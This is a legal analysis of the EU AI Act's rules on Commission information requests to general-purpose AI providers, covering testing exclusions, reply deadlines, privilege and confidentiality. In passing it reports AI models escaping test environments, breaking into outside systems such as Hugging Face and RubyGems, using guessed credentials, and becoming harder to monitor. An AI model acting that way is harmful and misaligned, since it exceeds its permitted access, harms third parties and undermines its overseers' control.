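The Commission can send a compliance request only to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. It is not always obvious whether a company has done so, or which duties it already has. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published a year before the first requests, explain how it interprets these limits. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

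### Models released before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 must take "the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. The page *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, still includes this deadline.

Suppose a company released a model in May 2025, has never published a summary of its training data, and received a request about that data in August 2026. The Commission cannot find that it has breached Article 53, because the company has another year to comply. The company could also refuse to discuss the model at all. It could argue that no information is "necessary" to assess compliance with duties it does not yet have to meet, and that Article 111(3) postpones the duty to answer as well.

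The Commission has the better argument, at least for some questions. Article 111(3) gives providers of older models more time to comply, but it does not exclude those models from the Act. Article 91 has applied since 2 August 2026, with no exception for them. The Commission also has to be able to check that a model is old enough to qualify for the extra time. It can therefore probably ask when the company released the model and what the company has done to prepare for 2027. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding full technical documentation before then, and a company that has not yet written the documentation can truthfully say so.

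A model's release date can be hard to establish because companies keep updating their models. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider later builds from that run is still the same model, and the extra time applies for the model's whole life. If the company in the example fine-tuned its May 2025 model and released the result under a new name in 2026, it would still have until August 2027. If it started again with a new pre-training run, it would have a new model and no extra time. The Commission would have to ask which of these happened, because it cannot tell from a version number.

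Most large developers have also released newer models, and many questions about those will in practice cover the older ones. For example, a company that uses one copyright policy for all its models has to explain that policy as soon as one of them is subject to the duty.

Even in 2027, providers will not have to retrain an older model to correct past actions if retraining is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They will have to disclose and justify such cases in the copyright policy and the summary.

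### Companies outside the EU

Because the Act covers providers in third countries, it can reach a developer that has never dealt with a European customer. Suppose a Korean laboratory sells a model to a Japanese firm, which builds it into an app and launches it in France. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model enters the EU market when the app launches there, and the Korean laboratory is its provider. The laboratory can avoid this only by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it does, the Japanese firm becomes the provider and would have to answer questions about a model it did not train.

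A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. A German start-up that adapts an American model with one per cent of the original computing power stays below it, so the Commission would have to send questions about the model to the American developer. Above the threshold, the start-up would be a provider, but it would only have to document its own changes. When they wrote the guidelines, Commission officials expected few companies to reach this level.

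The Commission can request information from a non-EU provider whether or not the provider has appointed a representative in the Union. A company without a representative is still a provider, and the Commission can write to its headquarters. Failing to appoint a representative would be a separate breach of Article 54.

### Open-source models

The open-source exemption exempts providers from the requirements for documentation and an EU representative, but not from those for a copyright policy and a public summary of training data. It therefore gave providers little protection from the copyright questions the Commission sent to more than 30 companies in August.

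A model that anyone can download may still not qualify for the open-source exemption. Under the guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use, bans passing the model on, or requires businesses with more than a certain number of monthly users to negotiate separate terms. The company that published such a model would have to produce technical documentation if the Commission requested it. A licence may require users to credit the developer, and it may restrict dangerous uses if the limits are proportionate and based on objective criteria.

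To be exempt, the developer must also not make money from access to the model. It may sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own platform and users there have to pay or see advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in return for access normally counts as payment too. Because a company's business arrangements, unlike its licence, are often private, the Commission may need to ask about them to tell whether a developer is exempt.

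### The dispute over testing

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models from the Act until the system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and other EU law still applies to the excluded work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 but not this paragraph.

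The exclusion matters because the hacks of summer 2026 happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thinks lawmakers never had escapes of this kind in mind, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the interview.

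A Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase". But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The two men or women would therefore probably agree about an unreleased model that stays inside its test environment. They disagree about one that gets out and does damage in the EU. For Scannell to be right about that case, four things have to be true:

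- the escape did not itself release the model;
- the exception for real-world testing does not apply;
- the model was not already on the market;
- the Act imposes no relevant duties before release.

Scannell's view of the escape is well supported. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either to a customer for first use or for the company's own use in the EU. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to apply this to an escaped agent. The term would not help much anyway. As Matteo Pistillo of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Article 2(1)(a), which brings providers within the Act, uses the term for AI systems and not for general-purpose models.

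The official's test, an effect on the EU market, does not appear in Article 2(8). It resembles the definition of systemic risk, which mentions a significant impact on the Union market, but that definition describes the risks a provider must manage and does not determine when the Act starts to apply. The virus comparison is a good reason to want a law that covers escapes, but it does not show that any provision covers them.

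Other EU law also treats loss of control differently from release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who said that the Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. He also asked whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

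The exception for real-world testing, in the last sentence of Article 2(8), probably just keeps other provisions of the Act in force. Recital 25, on the Future of Life Institute's site, says the exclusion leaves the "provisions on AI regulatory sandboxes and testing in real world conditions" intact. The exception is not expressly limited to AI systems, which could help the Commission, but elsewhere in the Act the phrase refers to tests of AI systems. Article 3 defines it that way, and *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* sets the rules for such tests.

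Those provisions also concern planned tests. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes them as temporary tests outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, so an accidental escape does not fit. The Commission could reply that a company that connects an agent to the live internet has chosen to test it in the real world. Google, for example, disclosed in September that a Gemini model had found information online during a cybersecurity test and used guessed credentials to enter three companies' systems. Calling this a real-world test is fair, but the exception for such tests most likely does not cover general-purpose models.

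### Tests of models that are already on the market

Article 2(8) excludes only testing that takes place before release. It does not cover an internal hacking exercise that a company runs on a model European customers already use. A provider of a model with systemic risk must meet its Article 55 duties during that exercise, even if the model does not escape and no one in the EU is harmed. Scannell's general statement about testing would be wrong if he meant it to cover this case, although his remarks about escapes concerned models in development. The official's condition about market impact would be unnecessary here.

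The company might answer that it was testing an unreleased agent. The agent is an AI system, so Article 2(8) may well exclude it from the rules for systems. But Chapter V applies to the model inside the agent, and that model is already on the market.

A new version of a released model raises the same issue. Under the guidelines, it is still the same model if it comes from the same pre-training run. The Commission could therefore treat a version that the provider regards as unreleased as a model that has been on the market for months. This broad definition gives providers of older models an extra year under Article 111(3), but it also narrows the testing exclusion. A provider that relies on the definition for the extra year can hardly reject it when the Commission asks about a test.

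The guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if a company offers it to no one but uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If a laboratory uses an unreleased model to run customer service for its European chatbot, the model probably falls within the Act. Recital 97 excludes purely internal uses that meet neither condition.

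Pistillo reads the Act more broadly than the guidelines do. According to Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting into service includes a company's own use in the EU, so Pistillo argues that the Act can apply when, for example, staff there start using an internal coding agent. This reading would cover much of what the leading laboratories do with unreleased models. But it is hard to reconcile with the recital's exemption for purely internal processes, and Pistillo describes the question as open. The guidelines' narrower reading is a safer basis for a request.

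Another exclusion, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It is unlikely to help a company that is testing a future product. Pistillo compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small-scale scientific experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. By analogy, the exclusion might protect a small model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave in order to study it, but it would not protect a commercial model just because the company was experimenting on it.

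### Duties that begin before release

The Commission's strongest argument about unreleased models is that some duties seem to start during development. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development, as the Commission's FAQ notes. The recitals describe this work as continuing throughout the model's life. In September the Commission told Soares that the obligations run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

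In the passages Pistillo quotes, signatories to the Code of Practice similarly promise to assess systemic risks during development as well as after release, and to continue developing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. However, it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to a model that the Act excludes. Breaking a promise in the Code would matter legally only where Article 53 or 55 already applied.

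Lawmakers expected the Act to have some effect before a model's release. The best evidence in the Act itself is the duty to notify the Commission when a company learns that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the pre-training run starts and may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

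But the definition of a general-purpose AI model weighs against Commission supervision before release, because it excludes models used for research and development before then. Recital 97 also says that providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market. The notification requirement can be explained as a narrow exception that gives the Commission advance warning, and it does not by itself mean that the Commission can supervise every test between notification and release.

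The two sets of provisions are reasonably consistent if the lifecycle duties apply only once a model is released but then also cover its earlier development. While a model is only in testing, the company has no general duty under Chapter V to run the test safely. When it releases the model, it must have documentation of the "training and testing process" and be able to show that it assessed the risks that arose during development. On this reading, a failed test is beyond the Commission's reach only while the company keeps the model off the market.

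The Commission appears to read its powers more broadly. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report that the Act required. If the models were unreleased, this means the Commission thinks the duty to report serious incidents can apply before release. Under the guidelines, that duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, including a model copying itself to outside systems, and other incidents that lead to harms listed in the Act. It may not cover every case in which a model breaks into someone else's computers.

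### Asking about a test and finding a breach

The Commission may be entitled to ask a provider about a test even if it could never fine the provider for what happened during the test. The table gives the most likely answers for a provider that already has a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

| Model in the test | May the Commission ask about the test? | May it find a breach of Chapter V? |
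|---|---|---|
| Already released | Yes | Yes, if the provider neglected a duty |
| Unreleased, but essential to a service the company sells in the EU | Yes | Probably, because the model counts as placed on the market |
| Unreleased at the time, released later | Yes, after release | Yes for missing documentation or risk assessment; doubtful for the conduct of the test |
| Unreleased and used only in tests | Probably, if the answer bears on a released model or on whether the Act applies | Doubtful, even if the model escaped |

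The last case is the hardest because Article 2(8) makes the whole Act, including Article 91, inapplicable to excluded testing. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to request information about the test or penalize the provider for it. Euronews reported that legal experts contest the Commission's power to investigate the summer's incidents.

The exclusion for testing does not put a company like OpenAI or Anthropic entirely out of reach of the Commission's requests, because it has other models on the market. If the company keeps the weights of its released models on the same network as its test environment, a model's escape from that environment is evidence about how well the company protects the released models, as Article 55 requires. The Commission also cannot tell whether a test falls under the exclusion until it knows which model the company used, whether customers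 already had access to it, and whether it came from the same pre-training run as a released model. The Commission appears to expect to ask such questions early, since it warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code of Practice may receive more requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle".

The wording of a request will affect how easily a provider can challenge it. "Describe the safeguards that separate your test environments from the systems that hold your released models" concerns existing duties. A request to "explain why your unreleased model attacked Hugging Face" is much easier to challenge if the provider has no duty concerning that model. A laboratory that has never placed a model on the EU market would not be a provider, so the Commission could not send it a compliance request under Article 91.

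To find a breach, the Commission would have to identify a duty that applied to the model at the time of the test. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission already has the legal powers it needs. But the power he mentioned is to restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open whether it applies to the unreleased model.

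The July tests also took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The duties had applied since August 2025, but under the guidelines, fines apply from 2 August 2026 to providers that are "not fully compliant on that date". A company that had repaired a faulty test environment by the end of July could argue that there was nothing left to enforce. The company would find it harder to argue this about an incident that it should have reported and still had not.

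## How the time limit for a reply is set and counted

The AI Act lets the European Commission choose how long a provider has to answer a request for information. Article 91(4), in the Commission's text, only requires each request to "set a period", so the Commission could give one company ten days and another two months for the same questionnaire.

The rules for setting and counting the time limit for a reply are in Articles 12 to 14 of the European Commission's procedural regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, two weeks before the first requests. Articles 12 and 13 expressly cover time limits under the whole AI Act. A provider could argue that the Commission had no authority to make them that broad, but would gain little by winning because the two articles mostly help providers.

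### How long the period has to be

Article 13 requires the Commission to consider all the relevant facts and interests when it sets a time limit, in particular the right to be heard and "the expediency of the proceedings or the investigation". It sets no minimum, although the same regulation guarantees a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The difference makes sense because preliminary findings accuse the provider of a breach and a request for information does not, so the Commission can give more weight to speed when it sets a time limit for a request. It still has a reason to allow enough time, because a rushed company may leave things out.

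A fair time limit depends on what the Commission requests. A provider must already keep its technical documentation up to date, so a few days may be enough to send it. The August question about how developers deal with outside safety recommendations is harder to answer, because a large company may have to find the recommendations, ask several teams what they did about them, and have lawyers check the answer. The Commission could set separate deadlines for the two kinds of material in one letter.

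The Commission did something similar under the Digital Services Act in April 2024, when TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app rewarded users with points for tasks such as watching videos, and the Commission worried that it could be addictive, especially for children. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for the app and until 26 April to answer its other questions. TikTok missed the first deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and gave TikTok until the next day to produce the assessment.

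Twenty-four hours is very short, but the Commission was asking for a document it thought TikTok should have written before the launch. It could make the same argument to the provider of a model with systemic risk, which must assess the model's risks under Article 55. The argument would not apply to a questionnaire that requires new written answers, as the August requests seem to have done.

### Counting the days

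Time limits under Article 12 follow the EU's general rules in the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), except that the period begins on the next working day. The general rules exclude only the day of the event that triggers the period. If a request arrives on a Friday, the period would therefore start on Saturday under the 1971 rules alone, but it starts on Monday under Article 12.

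It is less clear which event starts the period. Article 91 does not name one, so the period could start when the Commission sends the letter or when the provider receives it. These can fall on different days even for an electronic letter, since one sent from Brussels at 6 p.m. on a Monday in August arrives in Tokyo at 1 a.m. on Tuesday. The Commission could settle the point by stating in the letter when the period starts.

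Suppose the Commission notified a provider on Monday 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives for the first requests, and allowed it four weeks to reply (a period assumed for this example). The day of notification does not count, so the period begins on Tuesday 25 August. Seven of its 28 days fall in August and 21 in September, so it ends at midnight at the end of Monday 21 September.

The deadline could arguably be Tuesday 22 September. Under the 1971 rules, a period in weeks ends on the same day of the week as "the day which initiates the period". If that day is the Monday of the notification, the last day is 21 September. If it is the Tuesday on which time begins to run, the last day is 22 September, but the "four weeks" would then last 29 days. The reading that gives the earlier date is better, and a provider should work to that date.

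The deadline can depend as much on the unit of time used in the letter as on the number. The table applies the same rules to other hypothetical periods, again for a request notified on 24 August.

| Period in the letter | Last day to reply |
|---|---|
| 10 days | Thursday 3 September |
| 10 working days | Monday 7 September |
| Two weeks | Monday 7 September |
| 26 days | Monday 21 September, because the 26th day is a Saturday |
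| Four weeks | Monday 21 September |
| One month | Thursday 24 September |

Weekends and public holidays count towards the period unless the letter gives it in working days. If the last day is a weekend day or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. The relevant holidays are those of the EU member state or institution where the provider has to act. An American company with two weeks to reply would therefore have had to answer by 7 September, even though that was Labor Day in the United States. In the four-week example, a representative in Malta might claim an extra day because 21 September is a public holiday there. But the reply goes to the Commission, so the Commission's holidays are the safer guide.

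The 1971 rules also protect companies from very short periods over a weekend, because any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. They give no such protection for periods set in hours, a gap that Article 12 partly fills. If the Commission sent a provider a letter at 3.30 on a Friday afternoon giving it 24 hours to reply, the period would end at four on Saturday afternoon under the 1971 rules alone. The Commission could still set a 24-hour deadline under the AI Act, but Article 12 would delay the start until the next working day, so the provider would probably have until the end of Monday.

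The Commission can avoid most of these calculations by naming a date, as it did for TikTok's other answers. This is worse for providers if the date falls on a weekend, because the 1971 rules move a deadline past the weekend only when it was set as a period. If the Commission names Sunday 20 September, the provider has until the end of that Sunday. Neither regulation mentions time zones. The Commission would presumably use Brussels time, so a company in San Francisco would have until three in the afternoon on the last day.

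### Asking for more time

A provider can ask for an extension under Article 13, but it must ask before the period ends and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the request is "sufficiently substantiated" and whether the delay could harm the investigation. Even good reasons don't entitle a provider to an extension, because Article 13 allows the Commission to grant one only "where appropriate".

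A provider is unlikely to get more time by saying only that the questions are complex. It would do better to identify the questions it cannot answer yet, explain what it still has to do, propose a date, and answer the rest on time. Article 13 does not mention extensions for part of a request, but it does not rule them out.

The harm a two-week extension could do depends on the subject of the request. If a company has not published its training-data summary, rights holders have to wait two more weeks to learn why, which is a modest harm. If the Commission wants to know whether a model can still break out of a test environment, another incident could happen in that time. A provider asking for an extension in that situation might first describe what it has done to contain the problem.

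Asking for an extension does not stop the clock, and the Commission has no fixed time in which to decide. If a company asks on the last afternoon and the Commission has not decided by midnight, the original deadline stands. After that, the company can no longer use Article 13. The Commission may accept a late answer or send a new request with a new period, the next step Euractiv described for companies that do not reply. But the company cannot count on this, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with the first request.

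### When a reply counts as received

The requirement to reply digitally, with a qualified electronic signature, comes from Article 14. It probably applies to replies to information requests, because it covers "documents or any other information" sent to or from the Commission. However, Article 14 does not mention Article 91, and the regulation's opening article describes its scope as evaluations and fining proceedings. Since a qualified signature needs a certificate from an approved provider, a company that has never used one should arrange it well before the deadline.

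A digital reply counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement of receipt. Even then the provider may not be finished, because a file counts as not received if:

- all or part of it does not work;
- it contains a virus, malware or another threat;
- the Commission cannot verify the signature.

The malware rule could cause trouble for honest companies. Records of a test in which a model hacked another company may contain the attack code, and a virus scanner would correctly flag them. A provider that has to send such records should ask the Commission beforehand how to send them.

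If the Commission finds one of these problems, it must tell the sender without undue delay and allow a reasonable time to fix it. The regulation does not specify whether the corrected file counts as sent on the original date. If the first attempt was on time, the corrected file should keep that date, because fixing it would otherwise be of little use to a provider whose deadline had passed.

A provider may use registered mail only when exceptional circumstances make digital transmission impossible or extremely difficult, and may deliver documents by hand only if the post is also unrealistic. Either way, the reply counts as received on the day it reaches the Commission's address. Article 14 also covers information that a provider shares in real time through an API. The Commission decides how and for how long the information is shared, and may ask the provider to suggest other methods. Article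 91 probably does not allow the Commission to demand a continuous feed, since it refers to information supplied within a set period.

### A reply uploaded on the last day

The provider in the earlier example has a deadline of Monday 21 September. It uploads a complete, correctly signed reply at 10 p.m. that day, and the Commission sends its acknowledgement on Tuesday morning. Under Article 14, the reply counts as received on Tuesday, a day late.

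The Commission could use the text to defend that result. The regulation uses the day of delivery for paper documents, so its drafters could have done the same for digital files but chose a different rule. An acknowledgement also gives both sides a clear record of the date.

The provider has the better case, though. Article 91 requires it to provide the information within the period, and it did so on Monday evening. Article 14 fixes when the Commission receives a document, not when the provider has provided the information. The 1971 rules also give the provider until the end of the last day. If the acknowledgement decided whether a reply was on time, the provider could not use that evening, and a slow official could make a punctual reply late. The regulation requires the Commission to acknowledge answers to preliminary findings without delay, but does not expressly require this for replies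 to information requests. The provider would have a weaker case if the letter required the reply to reach the Commission by Monday.

Automatic acknowledgements from the Commission's system would largely solve the problem. Even without them, a fine would be hard to justify, because the Commission would have to show that a company that uploaded everything before midnight had acted negligently or intentionally. A provider can avoid the argument by uploading its reply a couple of working days early, which also leaves time to replace a broken file.

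### The deadlines set in August

The reply deadlines for the August requests, and any extensions, are not public. The Commission gave no deadline when it confirmed the requests, and neither The Star nor Euractiv reported one. The four weeks in the example are not an estimate of how long the companies had.

There is slightly more evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose replies the Commission was already assessing in December. If their requests went out in October, the companies had sent at least some answers within about two months. This timing does not establish the deadline, because they could have replied early, late or with an extension.

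The Commission may have sent them more than one set of questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that it had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these were the October questions or a later set. If they were a new formal request, they had their own deadline.

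## What a provider may refuse, and how it can challenge a request

The AI Act gives a provider few rules to rely on if it objects to a question. Article 91 limits additional information to what is "necessary", Article 78 covers confidentiality, and Article 94 covers procedural rights. The procedural regulation has no rules on legal privilege or self-incrimination. Most of the law on refusing a request comes from decades of EU court rulings in competition cases on what companies must tell the Commission.

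No court appears to have ruled on Article 91 yet, so applying those cases to AI providers is an inference. The inference is fairly safe where a judgment rests on general principles of EU law, such as the rights of defence, but weaker where the judgment rests on the wording of competition law.

### Necessity and a clear purpose

In March 2011 the Commission sent the German company HeidelbergCement a 94-page questionnaire as part of a cartel investigation. The Commission wanted details of transactions in twelve member states over ten years. It explained its purpose only briefly, saying it was looking into import restrictions, market sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in cement and related products.

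In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled the decision that contained the questionnaire. The Commission must identify the suspicions it wants to investigate, because otherwise neither the company nor a court can tell whether the information is necessary. It does not have to share its evidence or give a precise legal analysis, and it can be less specific at the start of an investigation. But by March 2011, more than two years after its first inspections and after several earlier requests, it knew enough to be clearer. The law firm Clifford Chance reads the ruling as a balancing test, under which a more burdensome request needs a fuller explanation (*EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's cement judgments*, 2016).

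Article 91 requires a statement of purpose in almost the same words as the competition rule, but the AI Office may have no suspicion to state. A court would probably ask instead whether the request identifies the duty clearly enough to show why the questions matter. In a copyright request, the Commission could meet this standard by explaining that it is checking whether the company has published its training-data summary. It would have to be more specific with OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had already briefed it on their incidents and handed over documents.

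Once the purpose is clear, a provider will struggle to show that a particular question is unnecessary. The chipmaker Qualcomm tried this during an investigation into its prices, when it challenged a 2017 request that the Commission had sent after formally setting out its case. The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected the challenge in 2019. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, it found that the Commission could continue gathering facts at that stage, in particular to take account of Qualcomm's own observations. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Qualcomm, Inc. and Qualcomm Europe, Inc. v European Commission* (2021). Reuters (2021) quoted the judges as saying that it was for the Commission to decide what information it needed to uncover an infringement.

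Meta lost a similar case, *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023). The Commission had requested every document from certain employees' files that contained particular search terms, and Meta argued that the terms would mostly produce irrelevant material. *T-451/20* (2026), a set of lecture slides on the case, summarises the General Court's test as whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it establish whether there had been an infringement. The Commission did not have to justify each search term separately. The court reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically contested, and would have annulled the decision only for those terms. A provider that objects to an AI Act questionnaire should therefore identify the questions it considers unnecessary and explain why, instead of challenging the whole questionnaire.

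Meta has appealed. A notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows that Meta also wants the safeguards that apply when the Commission searches a company's premises. In February 2026 Advocate General Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal, according to the court's press release *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). His opinion, which does not bind the judges, is that a request can be lawful even if it produces many irrelevant documents.

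If the same test applies to Article 91, the Commission could ask a laboratory for its security team's messages about a test environment without knowing whether they contain anything useful. The provider would have one argument that Meta lacked, because Article 78(2) of the AI Act requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. "Strictly" may give the Commission less room than it has in competition cases, but a court could also read the phrase as an ordinary necessity test.

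In *HeidelbergCement*, the Court did not decide whether a company must process or prepare data for the Commission. The company argued that it did not have to, but the Court annulled the Commission's decision on other grounds. A provider could make the same argument if the Commission asked it to calculate the computing power used in a training run. The argument would be weak if the calculation took an afternoon, but stronger if the request kept an engineering team busy for months.

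### Questions that force an admission

Companies have no general right to silence in Commission investigations. The leading case is *Orkem v Commission* (1989), which arose from a cartel investigation in the plastics industry. The Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if the answers or documents help prove an infringement. But it cannot make the company give answers that amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission must prove the infringement itself. The Court allowed questions about who had attended the producers' meetings. It annulled a question about joint steps to support price increases, because any answer would have acknowledged a price-fixing agreement.

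This rule very probably applies to requests under Article 91, because the Court based it on the rights of defence, which a company also needs in an AI Act investigation that could end in a fine. The table applies the rule to questions the Commission might ask after a model has broken out of a test environment.

| Question | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Describe the incident: what did the model do, and which systems did it reach? | The provider must answer. |
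| Send us the logs and any internal report. | The provider must supply them if they exist. |
| When did your staff learn of the incident, and did you report it to us? | The provider must answer, even if the dates prove a breach. |
| Explain why you failed to report it. | The provider can refuse to accept that it failed in a duty. |
| Was this a serious incident that Article 55 required you to report? | The provider does not have to concede the point. |

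A provider can object to "Explain why you failed to report it" because it assumes that the provider had a duty to report and broke it. The provider should still answer. It can state that it sent no report, give the relevant dates, and add that it does not accept that it had to send one. The Commission can avoid the problem by asking who decided whether to report the incident and which documents record the reasons, so providers can withhold very little by objecting to loaded questions.

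The privilege against self-incrimination may protect AI providers even less than it protects suspected cartel members. Many duties in Chapter V require a provider to have a document, so a truthful reply that the document does not exist largely proves a breach. A court would still probably treat a request for the document as factual. Companies that have not signed the Code of Practice also gain little by staying silent, because they have to show how they comply.

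An individual may have more protection than a company. In *DB v Consob* (2021), an insider-dealing case, the Court of Justice recognised a person's right to refuse answers that could expose them to punitive administrative sanctions, and distinguished this right from its rules for companies. A developer who releases a model as an individual could rely on that judgment.

The "Simple request" label on the August letters also matters because *Orkem* protects companies from being compelled to admit a breach. If replying was voluntary, a company that admitted a breach in its reply could hardly claim later that the Commission had forced it to. A cautious provider would state in its reply that it is answering because it considers itself obliged to.

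### Legal advice

EU law protects a company's correspondence with its lawyers, but only under conditions that could surprise an American AI laboratory. The Court of Justice set these conditions in *AM&S Europe v Commission* (1982), after a zinc producer refused to show legal papers to Commission inspectors. The company must have sought the advice to exercise its rights of defence. The lawyer must be independent, which excludes the company's own employees, and must be entitled to practise in an EU member state.

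In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the Court confirmed that EU legal professional privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. The dispute concerned emails between a manager and a company lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. The Court reasoned that in-house lawyers are less independent than outside lawyers, even when bound by the same professional rules, because they depend economically on their employer and have close ties to it.

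These judgments concerned inspections, but the protection depends on the type of communication, so it should also apply to information requests. Suppose that after an incident, a laboratory's general counsel in San Francisco emails the head of security that the company probably has to report it to the AI Office. If the email falls within a valid request, the company has to hand it over. The same advice from an outside firm in California would not meet the *AM&S* conditions either, unless an EU-qualified lawyer gave it. The company could probably withhold the advice if it came from an outside lawyer in Dublin.

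The General Court accepted in *Akzo* in 2007 that a company's internal papers can be privileged if it wrote them exclusively to seek outside legal advice. An incident report that engineers wrote to find out what went wrong, or to meet the Article 55 duty to document serious incidents, fails that test even if the company later sends it to a lawyer. A note asking the company's outside lawyers whether the incident was reportable could qualify.

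The *AM&S* conditions may also now be too narrow. In a 2024 Luxembourg tax case (C-432/23), the Court of Justice held that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects advice from a lawyer in any field of law. That could help a provider protect advice it received before releasing a model, when no investigation was expected. However, the case concerned an order to a law firm, and the Court did not overrule *Akzo* on in-house lawyers.

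A provider that withholds a document should tell the Commission, which could otherwise treat the reply as incomplete. In *AM&S* the Court expected the company to show that a document met the conditions for privilege without revealing its contents. In practice this means listing each document's date, author, recipient and purpose. If the Commission disagreed, it could order the company to produce the document, and the company could challenge that order in court. Article 91 does not mention such an order, so it is unclear how the parties would settle a dispute over privilege under the AI Act.

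### Trade secrets and personal data

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the AI Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. It restricts what the Commission may do with a provider's secrets, but does not let the provider withhold them. Article 53(7) supports this reading, because it applies Article 78 to documentation obtained from providers, "including trade secrets", which would be unnecessary if providers could withhold those secrets.

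The Commission must also secure the information against cyberattack and delete it when it is no longer needed. This matters to a company that has to describe how it protects its model weights, because the description would help someone steal them. The company could ask to show officials the most sensitive documents without sending copies, but Article 78 gives it no right to insist.

Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. Rights holders who want to know what a company trained its models on could request the company's reply to the Commission under the EU's law on public access to documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

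The European Commission's procedural regulation adds rules for information obtained for formal proceedings. The Commission can require a company to identify its business secrets and justify each claim, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the company does not. If it rejects a claim, it must give the company a week to object before disclosing anything. Companies that supplied documents voluntarily "agree" that others may gain access to them under the rules on access to the file. That could matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly handed over documents before receiving any request. These rules do not directly cover information that the Commission gathers before it opens proceedings, but a provider would be wise to mark its secrets from the start.

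A provider cannot refuse to hand over a document just because it contains personal data. When Meta objected on this ground, the President of the General Court ordered a special procedure, but only for sensitive personal documents unrelated to Meta's business. Meta had to put them in a virtual data room, where a few investigators could read them alongside an equal number of Meta's lawyers. The lawyers could comment before any document went on the Commission's file. Advocate General Rantos agreed that the Commission could obtain ordinary business documents containing personal data without this procedure. An AI provider could ask for a similar procedure if the Commission wanted records of users' conversations, which can be far more intimate than office emails.

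### Procedural rights under Article 94

Article 94, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, with the necessary changes. Under Article 18, an authority that takes a "measure, decision or order" against a business must:

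- state the exact grounds;
- notify the business without delay and tell it how, and by when, it can challenge the measure;
- hear the business beforehand, allowing it at least ten working days, unless the matter is too urgent.

A provider could argue that a request for information is a "measure" under Article 94, and that the AI Office must therefore consult it for two weeks before sending one. The wording is broad enough to allow this argument. But Article 91 lets the AI Office decide whether to talk to a provider before sending a request, which would make little sense if it always had to hear the provider first. Article 91 also has its own list of what a request must contain. The better reading is that Article 94 applies to steps such as restricting or recalling a model, and gives a provider little help against a request for information.

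### Suing over the request itself

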